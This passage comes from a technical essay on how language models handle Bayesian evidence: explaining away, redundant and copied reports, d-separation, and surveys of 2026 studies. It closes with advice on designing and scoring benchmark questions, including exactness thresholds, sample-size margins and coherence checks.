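Some of the remainder may come from how the students answered. Their slider started at 50, and Dettki and colleagues suggest that this may have kept answers near the middle. A narrower range of answers makes the index smaller, and the students' highest and lowest average answers were 66 points apart, compared with 95 for GPT-4o.

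The strict "or" also makes the task easy, because with priors of one half it reduces nearly all of the questions to logic. The effect is certain if either cause is present and impossible otherwise. A cause is certain if the effect is present and the other cause is absent, and impossible if the effect is absent. If the effect and the other cause are both present, the probability stays at 50%. Only the question where the effect is present and the other cause is unknown needs arithmetic, and the answer is 67%. One question describes a cause without its effect, which is impossible on this reading. A model could therefore get a high index and a nearly perfect fit by applying a few rules about "certain", "impossible" and "no idea", without weighing any evidence. This is a weak basis for the thesis's further claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash perform "genuine causal computations" on these tasks.

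The case for the models is better on Markov violations. A leak, meaning unmentioned causes of the effect, doesn't make the two causes depend on each other, so believing in one can't excuse the students. But they might have believed that the two causes tend to occur together, which nothing in the story clearly rules out. Later prompts to the models include the statement that each cause can bring about the effect independently, but this describes how the causes work, not how often they occur together. In an example from the thesis, somebody has set a sprinkler to stay off when it rains, yet rain and the sprinkler can still each wet the grass independently.

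Such a belief would also weaken explaining away. Suppose tests of the original machine still run 20% of the time overall but are running during 60% of faults, perhaps because the operator gets suspicious. Before anyone looks at the light, the probability of a fault is then 0.30 with a test and 0.05 without one. With the light on, it is 0.344 with a test and 0.486 without one, so the index drops from 0.547 to 0.142. The students' two supposed biases could therefore come from one belief. That belief would have to be quite general, since changing the stories and swapping "high" for "low" made no significant difference, and "rich get richer" may be the right name for it. Even so, the models were better than the students at following a diagram that has no arrow between the causes.

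Dettki acknowledges that a low leak isn't always best and that the prompts didn't specify whether the models should consider unmentioned causes. Supplying the numbers would distinguish models that can explain away from those that habitually assume a strict "or". A tester could describe the warning light twice, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and then 40%, keep the strengths of the two causes the same, and ask for the probability of a fault with and without a test. The index should fall from 0.547 to 0.095 if the model uses the numbers, but stay close to 0.9 both times if it assumes a strict "or".

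## Redundant evidence: when another observation should change nothing

In most of the examples so far, each new observation has changed the probability of a fault. Some observations should not change it, and a reasoner who doesn't notice this can become very confident on little evidence.

Suppose the operator relies on a reporter who can see the warning light. The reporter says the light is on with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. The reporter's mistakes don't depend on the state of the machine, so the report R adds one arrow to the network, E → R.

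Evidence can be redundant here in three ways:

- Something already known screens it off. The operator has seen the light on, and then the reporter says that it is on.
- It is a copy. The operator has the report, and then a colleague forwards the same message.
- It is unrelated to the question. The operator hears what the canteen is serving.

### The arithmetic of reports

Once the operator sees that the light is on, the probability of a fault is 0.0916 / 0.2716, or 0.337. If the reporter then says that the light is on, both numbers in that fraction are multiplied by 0.9. If the reporter says that it is off, both are multiplied by 0.1, and the operator learns only that the reporter made a mistake. The factor cancels in either case, so the probability stays at 0.337. The observed light screens off the fault from the report, which means that the report adds no information about the fault once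 the operator has seen the light.

An operator who can't see the light does learn something from the report. The reporter says "on" with probability 0.916 × 0.9 + 0.084 × 0.1 = 0.8328 if there is a fault, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if there isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

P(F = 1 | R = 1) = (0.8328 × 0.1) / (0.8328 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 0.9) ≈ 0.262

The forwarded copy leaves this probability at 0.262, because the colleague would have forwarded the message whether or not there was a fault. A second report from someone who looks at the light independently raises it to 0.327 by the same calculation, with probability 0.81 for two correct reports and 0.01 for two false alarms.

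Double counting means treating one piece of evidence, received twice, as two independent pieces. The first report multiplied the odds of a fault by 0.8328 / 0.26, or 3.20. An operator who multiplies by 3.20 again for the copy gets odds of 1/9 × 3.20 × 3.20 = 1.14, which is a probability of 0.533. (A milder version of the mistake takes the copy for a second reporter's observation of the light and gives 0.327.)

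The answer of 0.533 would be too high even with two real reporters. They both watch the same light, and the most they can do is establish that it is on. The probability of a fault is always an average of its values with the light on and off, weighted by how probable each is given the reports:

P(F | reports) = 0.337 × P(light on | reports) + 0.012 × P(light off | reports)

An average can't exceed its larger component, so no number of reports can lift the probability above 0.337.

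| Independent reports of "on" | Probability that the light is on | Probability of a fault | If each report multiplies the odds of a fault by 3.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.272 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.968 | 0.327 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.336 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.337 | 0.9999 |

With ten reports, the careless operator is practically certain of a fault that is twice as likely to be absent as present.

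### Finding irrelevant evidence from the arrows

A rule called d-separation often lets a reasoner tell that an observation is irrelevant without arithmetic. A trail is a route through the network that may follow arrows in either direction. Lin and Druzdzel (1997), in *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks*, call a trail active if every collider on it is in the evidence or has a descendant in the evidence, and no other variable on it is in the evidence. If no active trail connects two variables, the evidence d-separates them, and learning one can't change the probability of the other.

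Observing the light closes the trail F → E → R because the light is not a collider there. The same observation opens the trail F → E ← T, where the light is a collider, so news of a test matters for F once we have seen that the light is on.

Bigger networks have many trails to check. In *Bayes-Ball* (1998), Shachter describes a procedure that checks them all at once by bouncing an imaginary ball around the graph. The ball starts at the variable in question, as if it had arrived from a child, and moves as follows.

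| Where the ball arrives | From a child | From a parent |
|---|---|---|
| A variable nobody has observed | Goes on to all parents and all children | Goes on to all children |
| An observed variable | Stops | Goes back to all parents |

A variable that the ball never reaches has nothing to add. (Variables that follow from their parents by a fixed rule need a slightly different treatment.)

In this example, the network F → E ← T also has two reporters, E → R1 and E → R2, and a forwarded copy of the first report, R1 → C. The question is about the fault, so the Bayes ball starts at F.

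If the operator has seen the light, the ball goes from F to E, which sends it back up to F and T. From T it can only return to E. It never reaches R1, R2 or C, so none of the messages matters.

If the operator has only the first report, the ball passes through E and down to R1 and R2. Because it reaches R2, the second reporter's message could matter. R1 is observed, so the ball bounces back up to E and from there also goes to T. It can't pass down through R1, so it never reaches C.

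The copy is therefore another case of screening off, with the first report, R1, blocking the path instead of the light. This holds only if the arrow to C starts at R1. Somebody who thinks the colleague looked at the light will draw E → C, which leaves a path to C open, so C will count as new evidence and the answer will be 0.327. A language model given the story in words must first work out where each message came from.

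The canteen menu has no trail to the fault at all.

Shachter cites a theorem that d-separation finds every irrelevance that holds regardless of the numbers in the probability tables. Particular numbers can create others. In Shachter's example, a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't change the probability of winning, even though there is an arrow from that coin to the prize. It usually would if the coins were biased. Other evidence is almost irrelevant, as in QUITE's question about flatulence and amylase.

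A program can do these checks quickly. Shachter's procedure takes time at most proportional to the size of the network, and Lin and Druzdzel found that removing irrelevant parts of a very large medical network first made the calculation almost a thousand times faster.

### The missing category

Neither QUITE nor CLadder has a category for redundant evidence. Some of QUITE's randomly chosen observations are probably redundant, but the dataset doesn't label them as such, so its scores can't show whether models ignore them.

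Psychologists and economists have studied this problem in people for longer, under the name correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann found that many people double-counted information that reached them through several channels, although most had the mathematical skills to avoid it. Drawing their attention to the underlying independent signals helped a lot. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif and colleagues found that people largely failed to distinguish agreement between independent sources from agreement between reports that all relied on one source.

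Several groups ran comparable tests on language models in 2026. The test in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) is the closest to the reporter example, and each of its questions has an exact answer.

### Six reports from two sources

Each of their problems has a hidden state, 0 or 1, with a prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each hold a value that may differ from the hidden state, and each source sends three reports that may differ from its value. The hidden state corresponds to the fault, and a source's value corresponds to the light. The model receives all six reports, the source of each report, and all the probabilities it needs.

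Each report is right 65% of the time. Shao and colleagues varied the dependence δ, the correlation between two reports from the same source being right. The three reports are independent at δ = 0, while at δ = 1 they always agree, so the second and third add no evidence. In between, each further report that agrees adds some evidence, but less than the one before.

For example, suppose the prior is 50% and all six reports say 1. The exact probability that the state is 1 depends on δ.

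| Dependence δ | Value of a source's three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Exact probability | Probability if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.976 | 0.775 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.892 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.829 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The ceiling in the warning light example applies here too. At δ = 0.3, a million agreeing reports from one source would provide only about as much evidence as 1.77 independent reports, because they could establish nothing beyond the source's own value.

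Six models each answered 2,976 problems, 744 at each level of δ. Without any advice about dependence, they fell into three groups.

Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact answer on all but two problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on all but one. Neither model counted copies twice or discarded useful reports.

Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level. When three reports were effectively copies, it gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of the correct 1. Two older open models did worse, with weights of 3.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5 for Gemma 3 27B.

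GPT-6 Luna erred in the other direction. It answered with the prior on more than half of the problems. At the middle levels of δ, it gave three agreeing reports from one source less weight than a single independent report should get.

### Obeying the rule and getting closer to the truth

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This gives the exact answer when the reports are copies, but discards evidence when they aren't. In the reporter example, it would ignore the second reporter's account and leave the probability of a fault at 0.262 instead of 0.327.

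They then measured agreement and gain. Agreement is how often a model's answer was within 0.001 of what the count-once rule gives. Gain is how much the instruction reduced the squared difference between the model's answer and the exact posterior, averaged over the problems. A positive gain means that the instruction made the model more accurate.

| Model | Agreement with the rule at δ = 0, out of 744 | Gain at δ = 0 | Gain at δ = 1 |
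|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | −0.0440 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | −0.0441 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | −0.0295 | +0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | +0.0140 | about +0.003 |

At δ = 0, the models that followed the instruction most closely lost the most accuracy. Opus and Sol already had the right answers but changed them when instructed to. On a problem like the one in the earlier table, this means changing the answer from 0.976 to 0.775.

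Luna hardly followed the instruction. Its answer matched the rule's on 165 problems, but on 164 of them the rule's answer was just the prior, which Luna tended to give anyway. On the 415 problems where the rule's answer was not the prior, Luna matched it once. The instruction still moved Luna off the prior more often, on average in a useful direction, and that was enough for a gain.

Haiku followed the rule about equally often at both extremes (727 and 729 of 744 problems), but the instruction made its answers less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. With copies, its average squared error fell from 0.0312 to 0.0010.

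Counting how often models obey a count-once rule therefore measures whether they follow instructions. Only a comparison with the exact posterior shows whether they weigh evidence correctly. Adding such a rule to a working system might correct a model that overcounts, but it might also make a model that doesn't overcount less accurate.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which said that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that the value of other reports from the same source depends on how they arise, and that both overcounting and undercounting are mistakes. This note was almost harmless, with an average loss of at most 0.0002 for any of the four models in the table at any level of δ. But when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the stronger note did, with a gain of 0.0027.

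The models may differ partly because some could work out more before answering. Opus and Sol reasoned at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, though Haiku could still write some visible working. In a follow-up run on 998 of the problems, Haiku was told to give only the answer, and its exact answers dropped from 375 to 75, although that run also took place at a different time. This fits what Filbry and colleagues found in their protein worlds, where written working accounted for most of the difference.

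Difficulty with arithmetic can't fully explain Haiku's errors, though. Its answers were furthest from the truth at δ = 1, where the calculation is easiest because each source counts as one report. Haiku seems to have mostly ignored the dependence.

The prompt also made the test easier by specifying which reports shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other, so no model had to discover that a report was redundant. In a further control with a few hundred of these problems, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a verbatim copy or a paraphrase of another. Opus and Sol gave the same answer for the copy and the paraphrase, to within 0.0006, and their answers changed by exactly the right amount when the replacement was a new report.

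### Recognising a copy and still counting it

Real texts rarely include a correlation coefficient. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 stories without probabilities. In one story, messages disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Each message traces back to an original record of what somebody observed.

Part of the test changes the messages in three stages. First the same message appears again, then a different speaker passes on the same record, and finally that second speaker has a separate record. Only the last change adds evidence. The figures below cover the 300 most tightly controlled stories and show how many percentage points each change added to the share of choices for one of the two answers. That answer is presumably the one the extra messages support, since a separate record raised its share for every model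 with usable answers.

| Model | Message repeated | Another speaker, same record | Separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the right pattern, responding very little to repetition and strongly to new evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 counted repetition as evidence. GPT-6 Sol became less likely to choose an answer after receiving the same message twice. A person might react this way if they suspected someone was promoting a story, but nothing in the set-up described here justifies it.

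These figures don't translate into degrees of belief. The models had to pick one answer, so when the evidence is nearly balanced, a tiny change in belief can flip the choice. The stories also don't give enough information to determine a correct answer for comparison. The size of an effect depends on the story too. In another part of the same test, which also compared shared with separate records, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by only 0.7 points.

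When Zhang and colleagues asked the models directly which record each message came from and how clear it was, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol were right every time and Claude Opus 4.7 was right 97% of the time. Misreading the stories therefore doesn't explain the results.

They also tried to correct three Qwen models by adding an organised list of the facts and then a set of principles, including that repeated reports of the same evidence don't count as independent support. Compared with the list alone, the principles raised the effect of a separate record by about 20 points in each model. The effect of repetition, which should be zero, changed less predictably. For Qwen3.5-27B, it went from −12 to −17.

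Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, found the same gap between recognising and using in medical evidence. One clinical trial often leads to several papers. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a guide to reviewing medical research, recommends linking such papers and treating the trial as the unit of evidence. For the drug erenumab, for instance, one paper reanalyses an earlier trial, STRIVE, while ARISE is a separate trial.

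When asked whether ARISE or the reanalysis was independent of the first STRIVE paper, GPT-5.5 correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But in separate conversations, when it had to assess the first STRIVE paper and the reanalysis together, it marked the reanalysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The results followed the same pattern for an asthma drug and a kidney disease drug.

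In each of two further cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none, and GPT-5.5 still gave credit to the independent trials. Unlike the count-once rule of Shao and colleagues, this instruction let the model keep all the papers and their details. But five medical topics are a small sample, and repeating the same prompt five times doesn't make it larger. Krishna and colleagues also measured only a yes-or-no mark for independence, so the size of any resulting overconfidence is unknown.

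Models can also misweigh evidence when the prompt groups it wrongly. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and Wang kept the content fixed and changed only which records the prompt presented as belonging together. Wrongly splitting one group into several increased its effect by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate groups reduced their effect by 9 to 32. So models use information about where evidence comes from, but when that information is wrong, they double-count evidence or discard good evidence.

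Even correct information can cause some overcorrection. Shao and colleagues mention another 2026 test, *Copies or Sources?*, in which statements about sources could also weaken the effect of documents that were not copies.

### Why one formula can produce both mistakes

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) examines how a model that already leans towards an answer responds to a suggested one. For example, the model might be asked for 4 × 28 + 15 and told that a calculator reports 137, when the right answer is 127. The study ran more than ten million trials of this general kind on 12 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, covering eight subjects, including arithmetic, genetics and quantum mechanics.

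They describe the model's response with a formula for the log-odds of the suggested answer against some other answer:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + φ

Here φ is the influence of the message and w is the weight the model keeps on its earlier opinion. Bayes' rule requires w = 1. In arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, so they gave their earlier opinions too little weight. They usually gave them less weight when the message came from a tool than when it came from a user.

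Under the formula with w = 0.4, a model that starts undecided, with log-odds of zero, moves to φ after one message and to 0.4φ + φ, or 1.4φ, after a second message that also contributes φ. The right answer is 2φ if the messages are independent, in which case the model has undercounted, but only φ if the second is a copy, in which case it has double-counted.

Kawada and Kellis report that the combined effect of successive messages was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and that the order of the messages mattered, as the formula predicts. This doesn't show that the models discount copies, because the formula gives 1.4φ for both a copy and an independent message with the same content. A model that recognised a copy would have to respond to it less than to the independent message.

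Their other results give some reason to doubt that recognition would be enough. On logic puzzles, models that had correctly judged an answer invalid still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was suggested to them. Similarly, when GPT-5.5 assessed clinical trials, a correct judgement in one conversation had little influence on its answer in another.

### Evidence about something else

The remaining kind of redundant evidence is unrelated to the question. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions from three well-known collections, each with a supporting passage taken from a different question in the same collection. Such a passage should change neither the answer nor the model's confidence in it.

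| Model and questions | Confidence, question alone | Confidence, with the wrong passage | Correct, question alone | Correct, with the wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.851 | 0.714 | 67% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.827 | 0.690 | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 0.740 | 0.765 | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, science | 0.925 | 0.861 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.915 | 0.878 | 94% | 94% |
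| GPT-4o, mathematics | 0.924 | 0.890 | 24% | 20% |

The passages clearly distracted GPT-3.5 on science and trivia. They affected GPT-4o less. Its confidence fell slightly, and the changes in its accuracy were small for a sample of 200 questions.

When Kim and colleagues took the passages from a different collection, such as pairing a science question with a mathematics solution, confidence and accuracy moved closer to their levels without any passage. This suggests that the models often failed to identify a passage as irrelevant when its subject was related to the question. The mistake is understandable, because people who supply a passage with a question usually mean it to help, so not finding the answer there may be a good reason to suspect that the question has been misunderstood.

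The measure also has a weakness, because it records confidence in whatever answer the model gives, and that answer may change when the passage is added. A drop from 0.85 to 0.71 could mean the model became less sure of the same answer or switched to another one. The probability of a fault doesn't have this problem, because the hypothesis stays the same before and after the news about the canteen.

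## Building and scoring questions that tell the kinds of inference apart

When a model answers a question about the warning light incorrectly, several questions about the same network can often show why. The table lists likely mistakes of each kind, most of them from the previous four sections.

| Question | Right answer | What each mistake gives |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fault. How probable is it that the light is on? | 0.916 | 0.337 (reverses the conditional); 0.900 (forgets about tests); 0.272 (ignores the fault) |
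| The light is on. How probable is a fault? | 0.337 | 0.916 (reverses the conditional); 0.821 (ignores the prior); 0.667 (forgets about tests) |
| A technician has forced the light on. How probable is a fault? | 0.100 | 0.337 (treats doing as seeing) |
| A saboteur has broken the machine. How probable is it that the light is on? | 0.916 | 0.272 (assumes that actions never matter) |
| The light is on and a test is running. How probable is a fault? | 0.120 | 0.337 (ignores the test); 0.100 (lets the test explain everything); 0 (thinks only one cause can be present) |
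| A reporter says the light is on, and a colleague forwards the message. How probable is a fault? | 0.262 | 0.533 (counts the message twice); 0.327 (takes the copy for a second reporter) |
| The operator sees the light on, and the reporter says so too. How probable is a fault? | 0.337 | 0.620 (counts the report as new evidence) |

The table also shows that one wrong answer in the light example is too close to the right one. When the light is on and a test is running, the right answer is 0.120, but a model that treats the test as a full explanation of the light answers 0.100. Careless rounding could turn one into the other. Changing one figure fixes this. If a test on a sound machine turned the light on 40% of the time instead of 80%, the probability of a fault would be 0.459 with the light on and 0.214 with the light on and a test running, while the prior would stay at 0.100.

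*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used two current models' numerical answers to identify their reasoning error. One problem gives counts for 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians had charged some slowly and some fast, and their choice depended on the line. The model has to give the probability that a battery keeps most of its capacity if someone imposes a given charging speed. The right answers are 0.605 for slow charging and 0.275 for fast. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735 for slow, and GLM 5.3 answered 0.375 for fast. These match the shares of batteries that kept most of their capacity among those the technicians had charged slowly (132 of 196) and fast (39 of 104), so both models had treated an intervention as an observation.

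In separate questions, both models correctly gave the size of each production line and the success rate for each combination of line and charging, so they had all the figures they needed but didn't use them. Seven models gave 70 answers about interventions, and only these two clearly disagreed with the models' own figures.

### Questions in matched sets

A model that ignores the light also gets the technician question right. Adding news of a test, once after the operator sees the light and once after the technician forces it on, distinguishes that model from one that reasons correctly about the intervention.

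| Reasoner | Light seen on, before and after news of a test | Light forced on, before and after news of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | 0.337 → 0.120 | 0.100 → 0.100 |
| Treats doing as seeing | 0.337 → 0.120 | 0.337 → 0.120 |
| Ignores the test | 0.337 → 0.337 | 0.100 → 0.100 |
| Ignores the light | 0.100 → 0.100 | 0.100 → 0.100 |

Each of the three faulty reasoners gets two or three of the four answers right, so each would score 50% or 75% if the tester averaged over single questions. If the tester gives credit only when all four answers are right, all three reasoners score zero.

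*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) scores questions in pairs. Both questions give the same evidence, word for word, and only the causal claim changes. In one pair, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before some of the schools started a programme. That supports comparing the groups on sixth-grade mathematics, but it has no bearing on a claim about ninth-grade mathematics. A model that responds only to how favourable the evidence sounds will get one question right in each pair but no complete pairs.

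Kong and Li trained a simple classifier to read the right label from the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rather than grading written answers. The classifier averaged about 65% across the labels but got both questions right in only 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs. When they instead used the answer option that one of the models, Qwen2.5, rated highest, both answers were right in four pairs.

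### What each scoring rule hides

Suppose a model correctly puts the probability of a fault at 0.337 given the light, and we then tell it that a test is running. The exact answer is now 0.1198. The table shows how different rules score five possible replies. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact answer, with natural logarithms.

| Reply | Within one part in 10,000 | Within 0.01 | Distance | Direction of change |
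|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | wrong | right | 0.000 | right |
| 0.100 | wrong | wrong | 0.002 | right |
| 0.300 | wrong | wrong | 0.092 | right |
| 0.337 | wrong | wrong | 0.126 | wrong |
| 0 | wrong | wrong | 1.29 | right |

All five replies would pass a yes-or-no question such as "Is a fault more likely than not?" Guessing also raises the score on such questions. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 72% means it knew 44% of the answers. *Caliper* (2026) reports an average of 72% for five models on one version of its questions about treatment effects. On its questions about plain probabilities and correlations, the averages were between 50% and 52%. Scores near 50% could come from guessing, from always saying yes, or from a faulty method that works half the time.

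The tester has to decide how close a numerical answer must be to count as correct. QUITE's limit of one part in 10,000 rejects even 0.12, and because it is relative, it gets tighter as the answer gets smaller. With the light off, the probability of a fault is 0.0115, so an answer has to be within about 0.000001 of the exact value. BLInD's fixed limit of 0.01 is too loose for the same question, since it would accept anything from 0.0015 to 0.0215. A sensible limit is less than half the smallest gap between the right answer and the known mistakes. For the original light that means less than 0.01, and the tester should ask for three decimal places.

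Measuring how far each answer is from the correct probability avoids a cut-off, and it can rank systems differently from counting right answers. Schrader and colleagues found that the CausalCoT prompt very slightly raised GPT-4-Turbo's share of right answers on QUITE, but its root-mean-square error also rose, from 0.304 to 0.326, because its wrong answers were further off on average. Llama-3-8B got 7% right when asked directly, with an error of 0.521, while always answering 50% gets 0.9% right with an error of 0.363. Which of those two is better depends on whether near misses are useful.

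The distance also doesn't reflect the kind of mistake. Treating the test as the whole explanation is a conceptual error, yet it gives a distance of only 0.002 here. For a reply of 0, the divergence is strictly infinite. The table lists 1.29 because it follows Filbry and colleagues, who raise any probability below one in a million to one in a million before computing the distance.

Scoring only the direction of change makes sense when there is no exact answer. But it gives an answer of 0.300 the same credit as 0.12, even though a model that answers 0.300 has barely used the news of the test. It also fails when the right change is zero, as with a forwarded copy, because a model whose answers vary slightly between runs will almost always seem to have changed its answer.

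A tester who records the full number can apply any of these rules afterwards. Someone who records only "right" or "wrong" can't go back.

### How little 26 questions can show

QUITE has 26 explaining-away questions in its test set. If a model answers each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. At 50% accuracy this is

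1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 26) = 1.96 × 0.098 ≈ 0.19

So a score of 50% is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 31% to 69%. The margin of error is 12 points for QUITE's 62 evidential questions and 10 points for its 92 predictive ones. A margin of 5 points requires about 384 questions. Comparing two question types is harder because both scores are uncertain. Near 50% accuracy, a model's scores on QUITE's predictive and explaining-away questions would have to differ by about 22 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

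Even these margins are too narrow, because the questions aren't independent. All 230 come from 10 networks, and a model that misreads one network may fail every question about it. Adding ten more questions about the same network therefore helps much less than adding ten networks. Kong and Li used a different study for each of their 49 pairs, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole pairs at random and recalculating the score. Drawing single questions would have treated the two questions in a pair as unrelated.

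Matching also makes small tests more informative. Suppose model A gets 19 of 26 questions right and model B gets 13. If they answered different questions, the 23-point gap could easily be luck. But if they answered the same questions, and A got everything B did plus six more, the models differ only on those six. If the models were equally good, all six would favour the same model only one time in 32. The same reasoning applies when comparing one model's answers to questions about seeing with its answers to their twins about doing.

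### Checking answers against each other

All the rules above, except direction, need an exact answer for comparison. A coherence test needs only the model's own answers, and checks whether they could all be true together. One such check uses the weighted average from the section on explaining away, known as the law of total probability:

P(F | E) = P(T | E) × P(F | E, T) + P(no T | E) × P(F | E, no T)

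0.337 = 0.602 × 0.120 + 0.398 × 0.667

This is the law of total probability. The tester asks for P(F | E), P(T | E) and the two probabilities on the right in separate chats. Suppose a model answers 0.337, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.80. The weighted average of the last two is 0.44, not 0.337, so at least one of the four answers is wrong, although the test can't identify which.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. None of the models was coherent, though the larger ones came closer to coherence. Their errors resembled people's, and Zhu and Griffiths suggest that both arise because each answer gets pulled towards the middle of the scale.

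Their explanation implies that some tests will miss the bias. Suppose every answer is 0.8 times the right probability plus 0.1. In one of their sums, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), the extra 0.1 is added twice and subtracted twice, so it cancels and the model passes. In P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), one 0.1 is left over and the model fails. The weighted average for the light also barely detects this bias. The biased answers would give 0.370 on the left and 0.379 on the right, even though all four of the model's probabilities would be wrong.

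### Three audits from 2026

Potash applied the weighted-average test to seven models. In a typical problem, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and each source has a track record. The model gives the probability of closure, the probability that one source is careful, the probability of closure if that source is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careless. The mismatch is the difference in log-odds between the direct answer and the average of the two conditional answers, weighted by how likely the source is to be careful or careless. Near 50%, a mismatch of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The inconsistent answers about the light above would have a mismatch of 0.44.

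| Model | Average mismatch | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The mismatches almost disappeared in fault-diagnosis and news problems that stated every probability. They were largest when words such as "usually" replaced the numbers and the claim in question combined several smaller claims. Longer reasoning didn't help. DeepSeek used about 16,900 reasoning tokens per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400.

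Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to find out which mismatches were just instability. Gemini and GLM have the same average in the table, but GLM's mismatches mostly changed from wording to wording, so averaging several answers should remove much of the problem. A large part of Gemini's mismatches stayed the same across wordings.

A large mismatch was a useful warning sign. Each model's direct answers were two to five times further from the truth when the mismatch was large than when it was small. But replacing the direct answer with the weighted average brought it closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

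A model's performance also depends on which rule of probability is tested. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 to play the parts of 553 real participants from an earlier study and give its first impressions of the 2020 US election. Its probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state added up to almost exactly 1, whereas people's totals were off by about 0.25 on average. Yet in 18.8% of its judgements about two events together, such as winning both Ohio and Missouri, GPT-5 rated the combination as more probable than one of the events alone, compared with 58.5% for people.

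The set-up may explain much of the contrast. GPT-5 had access to only its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it gave Biden's chance in Ohio, it only had to subtract its earlier answer for Trump from 100. By the time most of the combinations came up, it no longer had access to the single-state answers.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked every question separately. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, on 160 items that each have exactly one of three labels. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model run without written reasoning, the sum was off by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities as numbers. When Li and colleagues instead read the model's probabilities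 of starting its answer with "yes" or "no", the sum was off by 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs.

They also sent every question to Jev twice, and its violations were about five times what its random variation would produce. The check on the three labels was more revealing. When Jev was asked about each label separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14. A pull towards 0.5 would raise that total, but it can't be the only cause of Jev's errors, because it would leave "X" and "not X" adding up to exactly 1, and Jev's total for those was also too high.

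### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Zhu and Griffiths give the example of somebody who thinks a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4. These probabilities add up to 1, so the beliefs are coherent, but both are wrong.

A model can also pass this check while making a mistake in reasoning. A model that ignores the prior will give 0.821 for a fault given the light. If it makes the same mistake on the other questions, it will give 0.319 for a test given the light, 0.551 for a fault with a test and 0.947 for a fault without one. The weighted average is 0.319 × 0.551 + 0.681 × 0.947 = 0.821, which matches its first answer. The model passes because all its answers would be correct for a machine that is faulty half the time.

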